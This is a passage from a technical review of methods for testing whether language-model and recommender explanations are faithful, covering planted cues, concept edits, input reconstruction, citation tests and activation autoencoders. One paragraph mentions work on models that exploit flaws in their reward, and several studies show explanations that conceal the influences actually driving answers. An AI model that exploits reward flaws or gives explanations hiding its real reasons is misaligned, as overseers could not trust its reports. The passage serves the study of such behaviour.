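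Tests with planted cues can also be informative when the answer stays the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had language models compare two summaries, one written by a traditional program and the other by a language model. They changed only the labels showing where each summary came from. The labels were absent, correct, swapped, or replaced with an official-looking but meaningless badge. When swapping the labels didn't change the verdict, they measured how much the explanation differed from the one written without labels. They report that false labels and meaningless badges substantially affected the models' verdicts and explanations.

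The main limit of a planted cue is that it tests for only one influence, which the tester already knows about. If developers train models to mention such cues, the scores could improve without any change in how the models report influences in ordinary use. Zaman and Srivastava raise this concern about existing work that trains models to disclose when they exploit flaws in their reward, because the final tests in that work closely resembled the training data.

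### Whole concepts, edited by a helper model

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) look for influences already in the question. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants, a 26-year-old woman and a 54-year-old man, was better qualified to be a nurse. In 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

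Their method applies this check to every concept in a question, such as the applicants' ages or their skills:

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts and suggests other values for them.
2. The helper rewrites the question with one concept replaced or removed.
3. The tested model answers the original and each edited question 50 times, with an explanation each time.
4. The helper decides which concepts each explanation credits with influencing the answer.

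The effect of a concept is how far the distribution of answers moves when the concept changes:

effect = Σ *P*(answer | edited question) × log[*P*(answer | edited question) / *P*(answer | original question)]

The sum runs over the possible answers, and the effect is averaged over the edits to that concept. The effect is zero if the answer distribution stays the same. The credit for a concept is the share of explanations that cite it as an influence. Faithfulness is the Pearson correlation between effect and credit across the concepts in a question.

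This resembles CCT but works with facts instead of single words, and it also counts the explanations of the original question.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man who help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the question is "Who is generally incompetent?" These are the results:

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect / credit | GPT-4o: effect / credit | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect / credit |
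|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| **Faithfulness** | **0.72** | **−0.34** | **0.45** |

All three models nearly always answered "Undetermined" to the original question, and the GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the helper removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues conclude that the mention of wealth helped trigger the models' safety training, an influence the explanations left out.

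Swapping the men's wealth so that the man who asked for help was the rich one made GPT-3.5 more than twice as likely to choose him, and its explanations left this out too. Removing a concept can therefore expose different hidden influences than replacing it.

A correlation over three concepts is very unreliable, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information across questions. The model treats concepts in the same category, such as identity, as having effects of similar size within a dataset, though not necessarily in the same direction. It also pulls each question's score towards the average. The plain correlation for GPT-4o, calculated from the figures in the table, would be −0.50, compared with the reported −0.34.

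For Claude, all three effects round to 0.03, so hardly anything in the question affected the answer. Its score of 0.45 (90% interval −0.18 to 1.00) must come from tiny differences and from the pooling. The clearest problem is that Claude credited the men's actions in 55% of its explanations although those actions had almost no effect, and the score doesn't capture this.

On 30 social-bias questions, the overall scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The older GPT-3.5 scored highest on both, but the intervals overlap too much for this ranking to be reliable. The individual cases are more useful. In one medical question, about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other concept. Claude never cited it in its explanations,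 but always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect.

### Deleting what the explanation leaves out

After the model's first response, Luo and colleagues use a helper model to find every concept that the explanation didn't credit and delete it from the question. They then ask the model the shortened question in a new session and give the user the new answer and explanation. If the first explanation didn't mention gender, the second answer can't depend on it, as long as the helper removed every trace.

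This is a repair and not a test, since it changes the answer to fit the explanation. The correlations between effect and credit improved greatly on questions with a planted cue, but less consistently on social-bias questions:

| Questions | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a planted cue | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.873 |
| With a planted cue | Gemma 4 12B | 0.335 | 0.924 |
| Social bias | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.786 |
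| Social bias | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.803 |
| Social bias | Gemma 4 12B | 0.622 | 0.819 |

The intervals for the social-bias questions overlap. Qwen3.5-9B gained almost nothing on these questions because its explanations credited different concepts from run to run. Each run therefore deleted different concepts, and new hidden influences replaced the old ones.

The mention rate for planted cues rises to exactly 100% because of the design. If the explanation doesn't credit the cue, the helper model, Qwen3.5-27B, deletes it, and the tested model gets the original question again. At temperature 0, which removes randomness from the output, the tested model then gives its original answer, so the question no longer counts as one where the cue worked. The correlations also depend partly on the method, because the same helper decides what to delete and later judges what the explanations credited.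 A consistent misreading by the helper could therefore improve the score.

Luo and colleagues point out that hidden influences are often irrelevant facts, such as gender in a hiring decision. In the medical example, however, Claude never cited the patient's mental state as an influence in its explanations, so this method would delete a potentially important clinical fact before Claude answered. The new explanation might well be more faithful, but it would explain Claude's answer to a different question.

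The shortened question could also serve as a test of sufficiency, applied to facts instead of highlighted words. If the answer changes when only the concepts credited by the explanation remain, either the explanation left out something that mattered or the deletion had side effects.

### Edits by the tested model

Madsen and colleagues have the tested model write the edit itself, so they need no separate editor or helper. In their example, Llama 2 70B rejects a candidate for a senior software job. They ask it for a minimal edit to the résumé that would make it answer "yes", and it changes a biology degree to one in computer science. In a new session, they show it the edited résumé and ask again. If the answer is now "yes", the edit was a faithful explanation. In the same session, the model might answer "yes" only because the conversation had just called for that answer.

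Two similar checks apply to explanations that mark the input. In the first, the model lists the words it needed, and the tester blanks them out. In the second, the model blanks them out itself. The model passes either check if it then answers "unknown". Both checks are close to comprehensiveness, but they need only the model's text. A model could pass the second check by blanking out the whole input, which would be faithful but useless, though this didn't happen in the experiments.

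No type of explanation was reliably faithful. On film reviews, edits worked best for Llama 2, lists of words for Mistral 7B, and blanked-out text for Falcon 40B. For Llama 2 70B, edits passed only on film reviews and lists of words only on two other datasets. Madsen and colleagues note that a failure is less informative than a pass, since another prompt might have produced a faithful explanation.

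Larger models are better at writing edits that flip their own label. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from one billion to over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and natural language inference. The share of edits that flipped the label rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

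The results also depended on the prompt. When the model had to name the key evidence before editing it, its edits overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as evidence, so the explanations were more plausible. But the edits flipped fewer labels, so the explanations were less faithful.

Kalyvas and colleagues take the effect of size as a sign that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. But larger models are also better writers and classifiers. If a model turns "a wonderful film" into "a dreadful film", nearly any competent classifier will change its label, so the edit shows little about what this particular model relied on. Madsen and colleagues accept that a model could pass by imitating people well enough in both steps, and would still call its explanations faithful. It would be useful to test each model's edits on the other models. If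 the edits change the other models' labels just as often, the flip rate mostly measures writing skill.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) adapts the check to free-text explanations by editing the explanation instead of the input. The model changes its explanation as little as possible to make it support a different answer. In a new session, it answers the original question with the edited explanation as context. If it switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

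This probably doesn't measure what the name suggests. An explanation that argues for another answer is much like a planted cue, so a model that follows any argument it is given would get a perfect score. The explanations in this study also argued for the *correct* answers to questions that the model had first got wrong, so they didn't explain the model's original answers. That suited the study's purpose of finding good examples for prompts.

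Dhaini and colleagues compared this measure with a second one, an average of three checks, and the two disagreed on about half of the explanations. Part of the disagreement may come from the cut-off, because they counted an explanation as faithful on the second measure only if its score was in the top quarter. Even so, the choice of measure affected which explanations passed.

### Weaknesses that the sources share

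Edits other than random insertions can also produce odd inputs. In the bake-sale question, removing the mention of the men's wealth gives "A man and a man were both signed up to help". Luo and colleagues include this example in their instructions to the helper. Planted cues can also have side effects. Zaman and Srivastava found that Llama 3 8B often wrote empty or garbled reasoning after they added a cue.

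An edit may also change several things at once. The phrase "a gay man" states both sexual orientation and gender, so a careless deletion removes both. The helper's instructions therefore include rules for splitting such phrases, but no rule can separate facts that depend on each other. For example, removing a patient's refusal to eat may change how a doctor would interpret the rest of the case.

The opposite problem arises when the input contains the same information twice. *ReCAP* (2026), which deals with explanations built from concepts acquired one at a time, notes that two duplicated concepts can each seem irrelevant when removed alone, even though removing both changes the result. Editing one concept at a time would therefore miss their influence. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts together, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

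The edits leave some influences untested. Luo and colleagues tell the helper not to treat the labels "Person 1" and "Person 2" as a concept, and to keep the answer options in the same order. Both rules have good practical reasons, but if the model favours whoever comes first, these edits won't reveal it. One attempt to test a wider range of influences uses agents that search for influential edits to open-ended prompts.

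A wider search takes more computation. The bake-sale question has three concepts, each of which can be removed or replaced, so there are seven versions including the original. At 50 responses per version, a single question takes 350 responses, not counting the helper's work. This helps explain why Matton and colleagues tested only 30 questions per dataset. A self-written edit takes three calls to the model, but it tests only the one change the model made.

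## What does rebuilding the input show when the explanation already quotes it?

An edit to the input can reveal only the influence of what it changes. Atanasova and colleagues also proposed the input reconstruction test, in which the tester builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation, runs the model on it and compares the new output with the original. If those reasons led the model to its original output, they should be enough to produce it again.

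Write *x* for the original input, *e* for the explanation, *f* for the label the model returns, and R for the rule that builds the new input. Then:

*r* = R(*x*, *e*)

the explanation is unfaithful if *f*(*r*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

The comparison is simple, but R is hard to write when the explanation is free text. For a highlight, the tester can just keep the marked words. Free text needs a rule that turns a statement into an input the model accepts, and Atanasova and colleagues had to write a different rule for each dataset.

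### How to turn an explanation into an input

Many explanations in e-SNLI follow templates, such as "X is the same as Y". In 2020, Camburu and colleagues compiled a list of templates that covers 97.4% of the explanations in the training data. R finds the template, then makes X the new premise and Y the new hypothesis.

In one example, the premise describes people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going in to work. The model labels this pair "neutral" and explains, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." R turns the explanation into the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat". The model now returns "entailment", with the explanation that one sentence rephrases the other. This contradicts its first explanation, which therefore fails the test. A better reason for "neutral" would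 have been that the premise doesn't mention work.

R accepts X and Y only if each is a sentence with a subject and a verb. The test would presumably have to skip "Not all men are tall", the explanation from the example of the man in the black suit, because neither "men" nor "tall" is a sentence.

In ComVE, where the model has to pick the sentence that violates common sense, R replaces the sensible sentence with the explanation and keeps the other. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", the model correctly picks the second and explains that "Monkeys have short necks." The new pair is "Monkeys have short necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", and the model picks the first, its own explanation, as the one that violates common sense.

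This rule keeps half of the original input, including the sentence that decides the answer. A competent model could pick out that sentence next to almost any true statement, so "Water is wet" would probably pass the test as an explanation of what is wrong with the claim about monkeys. A failure on ComVE is therefore more informative than a pass.

Atanasova and colleagues couldn't write a rule for rewriting CoS-E inputs, and suggest training a model to do it. In their example, the question asks why people couldn't understand a drunk man, and the options are "lower standards", "slurred speech" and "falling down". The explanation is "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking." The rewritten question is "What do drunk people have difficulty with?", and the option "slurred speech" becomes "speaking". Nearly any competent model would get this right, because the new question repeats the explanation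 without its last word. A correct answer would therefore depend more on the rewriting than on the tested model's original reasons.

### What the test found

These are the results for the four T5-base set-ups that were also tested with counterfactual edits. R worked for every input in ComVE but for fewer than half of those in e-SNLI. The fourth column is the third divided by the second.

| Set-up | e-SNLI: inputs rebuilt | e-SNLI: unfaithful, share of all inputs | e-SNLI: unfaithful, share of rebuilt inputs | ComVE: unfaithful |
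|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, label not given | 39.5% | 7.7% | 19.5% | 36.9% |
| Two models, label not given | 40.0% | 9.7% | 24.3% | 22.7% |
| One model, label given | 44.9% | 7.8% | 17.4% | 40.3% |
| Two models, label given | 43.3% | 9.3% | 21.5% | 28.5% |

Atanasova and colleagues also mention "up to 14%" for e-SNLI in their text, but no figure in their own table is that high.

They take the large difference between the datasets as a reason to use several kinds of test, since the counterfactual edit test found a smaller one. Parcalabescu and Frank see the large difference as a shortcoming of task-specific rules. Part of it arises because e-SNLI explanations that R can't process are counted as if nothing were wrong with them. Leaving these out roughly halves the average gap between the datasets.

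The same models can also rank very differently on the two tests. On ComVE, the single model that had its label available had the best combined figures on the counterfactual edit test but did worst on the input rebuilding test.

Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the ComVE version with 11 open models, all now old, on 100 examples each. The share of explanations that passed ranged from 0% for two of the Falcon models to 100% for GPT2. GPT2 is by far the weakest of these models, and its 49% accuracy on the task was about the same as guessing. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute its extreme scores on such tests to its being insensitive to changes in the input. A model that always answers "the first sentence" would pass every time, whatever its explanations were, because the rebuilt pair keeps the nonsensical sentence in its old position.

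The three models that did the task well (91% to 94% accuracy) passed in 46% to 48% of cases, about what one would expect if the second answer were unrelated to the first. Their explanations may have been poor, but a long explanation that discusses both sentences is also a strange replacement for one of them. The scores on the existing tests varied a lot between runs too, because the models wrote different explanations each time.

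### If the explanation quotes the input, only sufficiency remains

Many explanations need no translation because they already consist of parts of the input. "Because you watched S1 and S2" names two items from the interaction history, and a cited answer names some of the retrieved documents. Let *S* be the parts that the explanation cites. The natural way to rebuild the input is to keep *S* and drop the rest:

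R(*x*, *e*) = *S*

the explanation passes if *f*(*S*) = *f*(*x*)

When the explanation quotes the input, the reconstruction test is the same as flip sufficiency. The test was meant to extend that idea to explanations that aren't part of the input, so it adds nothing new here.

The test also inherits two weaknesses. The model never runs on the parts outside *S*, so the test can't detect an influence that the explanation left out. If the model's output is deterministic, an explanation that cites the whole input always passes, because *S* equals *x*. The counterfactual edit test has the same problem with explanations that repeat the whole input.

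The test is easy to pass in the toy recommender, where the history contains four space films and a comedy. The explanation cites S1 and S2. With only those two films in the history, X scores 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is above Y's constant 0.4, so the explanation passes. Any two space films would give the same result, and they make up six of the ten possible pairs. The other four pairs contain the comedy and one space film, so X scores only 0.3 and they fail.

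Longer citations have it easier still:

| Films cited | Possible citations | Citations that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

An explanation that cites all three films can't fail, so "Because you watched S1, S2 and the comedy" passes even though the recommender ignores the comedy. S1 did raise the score of X, but "Because you watched S1" fails. A developer who chose the explanation style with the highest pass rate would end up with long lists of films.

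Suppose the top item is a film that scores 1.0 for everyone. It stays on top whichever films the tester keeps, so every citation passes, even one that cites only the comedy. All of these citations are unfaithful, because the history did not affect the recommendation. This is the recommender's equivalent of GPT2's perfect score on ComVE.

### Three repairs

One repair compares the citation with random ones of the same size, much as DeYoung and colleagues scored random highlights next to real ones:

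corrected score = pass(*S*) − share of all subsets of size |*S*| that pass

Here pass(*S*) is 1 if the output stays the same and 0 if it changes. For a long history, the tester would estimate the second term from a sample of subsets.

Another option is a penalty for length, such as half the share of the history that the explanation cites. The tester can also pair the test with removal and require that the output changes when the cited films are missing. These are the results for X in the toy example:

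| Films cited | Keep only these | Minus random control | Minus length penalty | Top item changes if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | fail | 0 | −0.1 | no |
| S1, S2 | pass | 0.4 | 0.8 | no |
| S1, S2, comedy | pass | 0 | 0.7 | no |
| S1, S2, S3 | pass | 0 | 0.7 | yes |
| S1, S2, S3, S4 | pass | 0 | 0.6 | yes |
| All five | pass | 0 | 0.5 | yes |

Only the citation with all four space films is both complete and accurate, and no column distinguishes it from the others. It gets no credit under the random control, because any four films would have passed. The control does work correctly for the universally popular film, where every citation scores 1 − 1 = 0.

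The length penalty stops the explanation from listing everything, but it gives two space films a higher score than four. This rewards leaving out S3 and S4, even though they mattered just as much as S1 and S2. The penalty doesn't help with the popular film either, because any single film would score 0.9, including the comedy.

The removal test also shows that the popular film's recommendation doesn't depend on the cited films, because it stays on top whichever of them are deleted. For X, however, an explanation citing S1 and S2 fails the test, since the other two space films are enough to keep X on top, while an explanation citing all five films passes. Adding the length penalty to the removal requirement would rule out the full list, but the best score would then go to any three space films, leaving out the fourth.

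### A correct citation can come after the answer

Cited answers pose a further difficulty because a language model can often produce the answer without any documents. If asked for the capital of Germany, the model will probably answer "Berlin" whether the tester keeps the cited document, a different one or none.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents to cite. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, since the cited documents can't have influenced an answer that already existed. But if the search finds a document that supports the answer, a model that receives only this document will most likely give the same answer, and the citation will pass the test.

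Adding a removal test doesn't solve this. Wallat and colleagues consider a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. They point out that even when all three conditions hold, changing the document need not change the answer, because the model may use another document or its memory instead. An unchanged answer after removal therefore doesn't show whether the citation was faithful.

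They instead tested whether a few matching words are enough to attract a citation. The model was Command R+, which its developer, Cohere, trained to answer from retrieved documents. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five documents and cites them.
2. The testers take a short statement with a citation, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. They append these words to a document that the model had not cited for this statement.
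4. The model answers again, and the testers check whether it now cites the altered document for the same statement.

The model repeated the statement in 63% to 70% of cases. When the altered document was random, the model then cited it in 12% of cases (116 of 936). It did so in 57% of cases for documents it had judged relevant but never cited, and in 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

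The 57% is thus a rate for words the testers planted in relevant documents, not an estimate for the citations users ordinarily see. Wallat and colleagues assume that a citation of such a document is a sign of post-rationalization. This is plausible for random documents, but a relevant document about penguins might support the answer once it contains "Emperor penguin", and the model could have used it. The large gap between 12% and 57% also suggests that the model wasn't simply matching words. Wallat and colleagues note that the test assumes the inserted text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, which they couldn't check without looking inside the model. They describe the test as preliminary, and it covers only one model, now old, and one set of questions.

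### A description can be sufficient and still be false

A related problem has come up in research on models' internal states, where reconstruction is a training target. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for explaining activations. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one layer and one token. One copy of the model learns to describe the activation in English, and a second copy learns to rebuild it from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation more accurate.

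Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this score rewards sufficiency and not faithfulness. Their example is a description that lists words which activate the state, such as "sorry", and then claims that the model is about to soften bad news. If the second copy needs only the list of words to find the right activation, the claim about bad news could be missing or false without affecting the score. They also repeat a concern of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that a description could score well by quoting the text the model was reading, though there is no sign that this has happened.

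*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four of these systems that Anthropic had released for open models. Given only the description, a helper model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Yet the text contradicted or failed to support more than three quarters of the claims in the descriptions. When Lek and colleagues trained three such systems themselves, better reconstruction came with more unsupported claims and worse writing, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Both studies checked claims against the text, so neither can establish whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true.

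Another 2026 paper, Denamganaï's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, bears directly on the random control. Denamganaï used the second copy to judge which of several descriptions best fits an activation. The original description fit better than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from the original in a single false claim, the original fit better only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions are true, but given what Lek and colleagues found, some of the claims he replaced may already have been false, which would make this comparison less informative. Even so, the two results show that a method can succeed every time against random alternatives and still nearly fail against similar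 ones.

For a recommender, a stricter control would replace one cited film with a similar film that the explanation left out. Replacing S2 with S3 leaves X at 0.5, so citing S1 and S2 has no advantage under this control. The explanation's score of 0.4 against random pairs came entirely from the four pairs that include the comedy. That score is evidence that the space films mattered, but not that S1 and S2 mattered more than the other two space films.

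## Why do these tests fit recommendation badly?

Flip tests come from classification, and a recommender breaks most of their assumptions:

| What the tests assume | What happens in a recommender | Kind of obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The output is one of a few labels | The output is a ranking of thousands of items | Engineering |
| "The output changed" has one meaning | A lower score, a new top item and an exit from the list are different events | Principle |
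| Parts of the input matter separately | Many items in the history do the same job | Principle |
| The model stays the same while the input changes | In some recommenders, the history is training data | Engineering |
| The explanation names the edited part | The explanation names a taste or a genre | Both |
| The output depends on the input | A popular item may come first for everyone | Principle |
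| The edited input resembles a real one | The edited history may fit no real user | Both |
| It is clear whose reasons the explanation should give | One model ranks and another writes the reason | Principle |

An obstacle is an engineering problem here if more computing power or better software would remove it, and a problem of principle if a tester with unlimited resources would still face it.

### Thousands of labels and several kinds of flip

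A trained editor would have more than 3,000 films as possible targets in MovieLens-1M, a standard collection of film ratings, compared with two target labels in natural language inference.

Limiting the possible replacements to a shortlist solves most of this problem. *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) introduced ACCENT, which looks for a small set of items in the user's history whose removal would put a different item first. It considers only the other items on the original top-K list as replacements. Extending that list from 5 items to 20 changed the success rate by less than one percentage point, so the size of the catalogue seems to matter little.

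A flip is harder to define in recommendation. ACCENT requires a new top item. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *From Top-1 to Top-K*, a comparison of eleven explanation methods, require the recommended item to leave the top-K list. Varasteh, McKinnie and Burke (2026), in *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations*, require it to fall ten places. Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, also tried requiring only that its score fall to that of the item originally in place K. About 30% of the edits that achieved this left the item in the top K, because the scores of other items had fallen too.

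The toy recommender shows how these definitions disagree. Suppose that the service displays two films and that every film other than X and Y scores below 0.1. Removing space films one at a time gives these results:

| Films removed | Score of X | Score of Y | Lower score for X? | New top item? | X leaves the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | yes | no | no |
| S1, S2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | yes | no | no |
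| S1, S2, S3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | yes | yes | no |
| S1, S2, S3, S4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | yes | yes | no |

The same three removals count as a success under one definition and a failure under another. Both definitions are valid, because a user who asks why X came first needs a different test from one who asks why X was on the list at all. More computing power cannot settle which question the explanation was meant to answer.

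A tester can also ask about the list as a whole. Nguyen and colleagues look for one edit that removes every item on it, and score the result as follows:

share displaced = number of the original K items that leave the list / K

They also use a version that gives more weight to the top positions. Both versions equal 0 if the items only swap places within the list, so neither would show that Y had overtaken X.

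### Redundant histories hide real influences

In the table above, X loses first place only after the third removal. Removing S1 and S2 leaves X ahead, 0.5 to 0.4, so a flip test shows no effect, even though each removal lowered X's score. The result would be the same for any other single film or pair.

The problem gets worse as the history grows, because the more films there are that reflect a taste, the less any one of them can change the ranking. X stays ahead as long as two space films remain and falls behind when only one is left. For a user with *n* space films, the test would therefore have to remove *n* − 1 of them before X fell behind, or 39 for someone who has watched 40.

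Inserting a film can't put Y first either, because a fifth space film would raise X to 1.1 and another comedy would change nothing. The counterfactual edit test would never produce a flip, so it would never check an explanation.

There is also no single correct set of films to cite, since removing any three of the four space films displaces X. Varasteh and colleagues found something similar in real recommenders when they compared the sets that two methods removed to displace the same items. The average overlap was between 0.16 and 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of each list. An explanation that leaves out the films in one such set may therefore still name films that mattered.

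A better search wouldn't solve this, because the smallest set that displaces X contains three films. The problem comes from relying on flips, since a test that tracked the score would detect the 0.2 that each film contributes.

### How many films does a tester have to remove?

Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, measured this on MovieLens-1M. Their recommender was a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a user's history into a short numerical description and then scores every film from it. They used seven methods to choose which films to remove, with the aim of pushing the top film out of the top five:

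| Method | Successful cases | Average removals | Successful cases with fewer than three removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCENT | 99% | 10.4 | 7% |
| SPINRec | 100% | 12.3 | 5% |
| LXR | 93% | 15.9 | 0% |
| Cosine similarity | 96% | 16.2 | 2% |
| Jaccard similarity | 95% | 16.4 | 2% |
| LIME-RS | 84% | 18.5 | 1% |
| SHAP | 76% | 20.8 | 1% |

The averages are probably too low for the weaker methods, because cases that needed more than 50 removals count as failures and are left out. If each of SHAP's failures counted as 51 removals, its average would be about 28.

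An explanation like "because you watched S1 and S2" names two films. If removing two films hardly ever changes the recommendation, almost every such explanation will fail a flip test, even one that names the two most influential films in the user's history.

The methods might have missed smaller sets. Varasteh and colleagues searched for them by brute force on the same dataset. They included only users for whom LXR, a neural network trained to score history items by their influence, had needed no more than 20 removals. Even in these easier cases, the smallest sets they found contained seven films on average, compared with 8 to 11 for the methods they tested. The true minimum could be lower, because the abstract describes the search as covering only part of the space, and a user with the average history of 95 films has about 11 billion possible sets of seven.

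Other studies report much smaller sets, but usually for an easier task or with many failures. Tran and colleagues needed only three to five films on average, but they used a smaller MovieLens dataset and only had to change the top item. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues on MovieLens-1M, ACCENT removed about one film per recommendation and displaced the recommended film in only 15% to 18% of cases, while LXR removed about 11 and succeeded in 76% to 81%. ACCENT's average of 10.4 in the table above is presumably higher because the search continued until the film left the list, though the recommenders also differed.

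The length of the history also matters. On a set of Amazon fashion reviews, where users averaged only five or six interactions, LXR displaced the recommendation in 70% to 74% of cases by removing fewer than two items.

### When the history is training data

Classification tests run the same trained model on an edited input. This also works for the variational autoencoder, which takes the user's history as its input. But the recommenders that Tran and colleagues studied learn a separate set of numbers for each user during training. To find out what such a model would have recommended without a certain film, a tester has to delete the film's rating and retrain the model.

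ACCENT avoids retraining by estimating how an edit would change the scores. When Tran and colleagues retrained the models, the predicted replacement took first place in about 57% of cases for one recommender and 82% for the other. A tester who relied on the estimates alone would therefore often draw conclusions from flips that don't happen. Retraining for every edit takes a lot of computation, but it gives the right answer, so this is an engineering obstacle.

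### Explanations that name tastes instead of films

Suppose a tester adds a space film to someone's viewing history, and the recommender's explanation is "because you like films set in space". Searching the explanation for the film's title finds nothing, although the explanation clearly covers the film.

A helper model could judge whether a film fits the description, but a broad description fits nearly any film. "Because you enjoy good films" would pass the test because it covers any film the tester inserts, just as an explanation that repeats its whole input would.

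Cahlik and colleagues measured both sides of this problem. A list of 15 films is too long to show to a user, so they had small language models summarise each removal set in a phrase. Each model received the release years and genres of up to 20 removed films and up to 20 films that stayed in the history. It did not receive the titles, so it couldn't draw on what it already knew about the films. They then scored the summaries as follows:

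correctness = average match between the summary and the removed films

informativeness = correctness − average match between the summary and the films that stayed

A classifier trained on human judgements decided whether a film matched a summary, and was right in 92 of 100 test cases. Correctness runs from 0 to 1. Informativeness runs from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 when a summary fits both groups of films about equally well.

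Across all combinations of removal method and language model, average correctness ranged from 0.29 to 0.52 and average informativeness from 0.07 to 0.22. Some of the models had extra training on pairs of better and worse summaries, which usually raised both scores. The combination with the highest correctness, 0.52, had an informativeness of 0.13, so its summaries also matched 39% of the films that stayed.

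Individual summaries show the trade-off:

| Summary ("because you watched ...") | Match with removed films | Match with films that stayed | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "comedy and drama films from 1990s" | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| "adventure romances from 1995" | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| "drama films from 1960s to 1990s" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s" | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 |

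The last summary describes the films that stayed better than the ones whose removal displaced the recommendation.

Cahlik and colleagues conclude that the summaries remain grounded in the removal sets. The scores support only a weak version of this conclusion, since a typical summary fits fewer than half of the removed films and nearly as many of the others. The language models may not be the only reason for the poor fit. The recommender works from which films people watched, so the films that influenced its output need not share a genre or a decade.

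Neither score involves running the recommender again. A more direct test would remove every film that fits the summary and check whether the recommendation changes, but this would favour broad summaries, because the test would then remove most of the history.

### Popularity can decide the output

A flip test can't distinguish X from a film that scores 1.0 for everyone. Both would keep first place without S1 and S2, but the other film's score doesn't depend on the history at all, whereas X's score depends on so much of it that removing two films doesn't change its rank.

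Emptying the history would separate them in the toy example, because X would drop to 0.1 and fall behind Y, while the popular film would stay first. Real systems seem to behave similarly. Varasteh and colleagues tested a recommender based on matrix factorization, which represents each user and film by a short list of numbers. Even with the best of four removal methods, the top film never fell ten places for 17% of MovieLens-1M users. Taken literally, their definition includes removing the entire history. They suggest that very popular films may be the reason, and that such recommendations need an explanation based on the whole user base, which editing one user's history cannot test.

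Popularity also affects which films end up in the removal sets. Hasami and Mansoury (2025), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models*, argue that ACCENT tends to select popular films because they have more weight in training. A user who mostly watches obscure films may then receive an explanation full of blockbusters. They measure the mismatch in two ways:

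distribution mismatch = Σ (*h* − *c*)² / *c*

average deviation = mean over users of (average popularity of the removal set − average popularity of the history)²

Here *h* is the share of all history items in a given popularity band, *c* is the share of all removal-set items in that band, and the sum runs over the bands. Low values are good for both.

To reduce the mismatch, they have a language model write a profile of the user's tastes. They then drop the films whose absence would change this profile most, on the theory that these are out of character, and run ACCENT on the rest. They tested this on the users with the most mainstream and the most niche tastes in two datasets. The distribution mismatch was:

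| Dataset | Users | ACCENT | ACCENT after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Niche | 8.58 | 5.24 |
| MovieLens-1M | Mainstream | 21.58 | 16.25 |
| Amazon video games | Niche | 3.83 | 9.13 |
| Amazon video games | Mainstream | 14.29 | 6.06 |

Hasami and Mansoury write that their method scored best for all groups, but the mismatch more than doubled for niche users on Amazon. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. On MovieLens-1M, ACCENT also found no removal set in 21.2% of cases, up from 14.6%.

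Both measures rise whether a set is too obscure or too popular for the user, so a high value alone doesn't show a bias towards popular films. For mainstream users on MovieLens-1M, the filter shifted the explanations towards *more* popular films.

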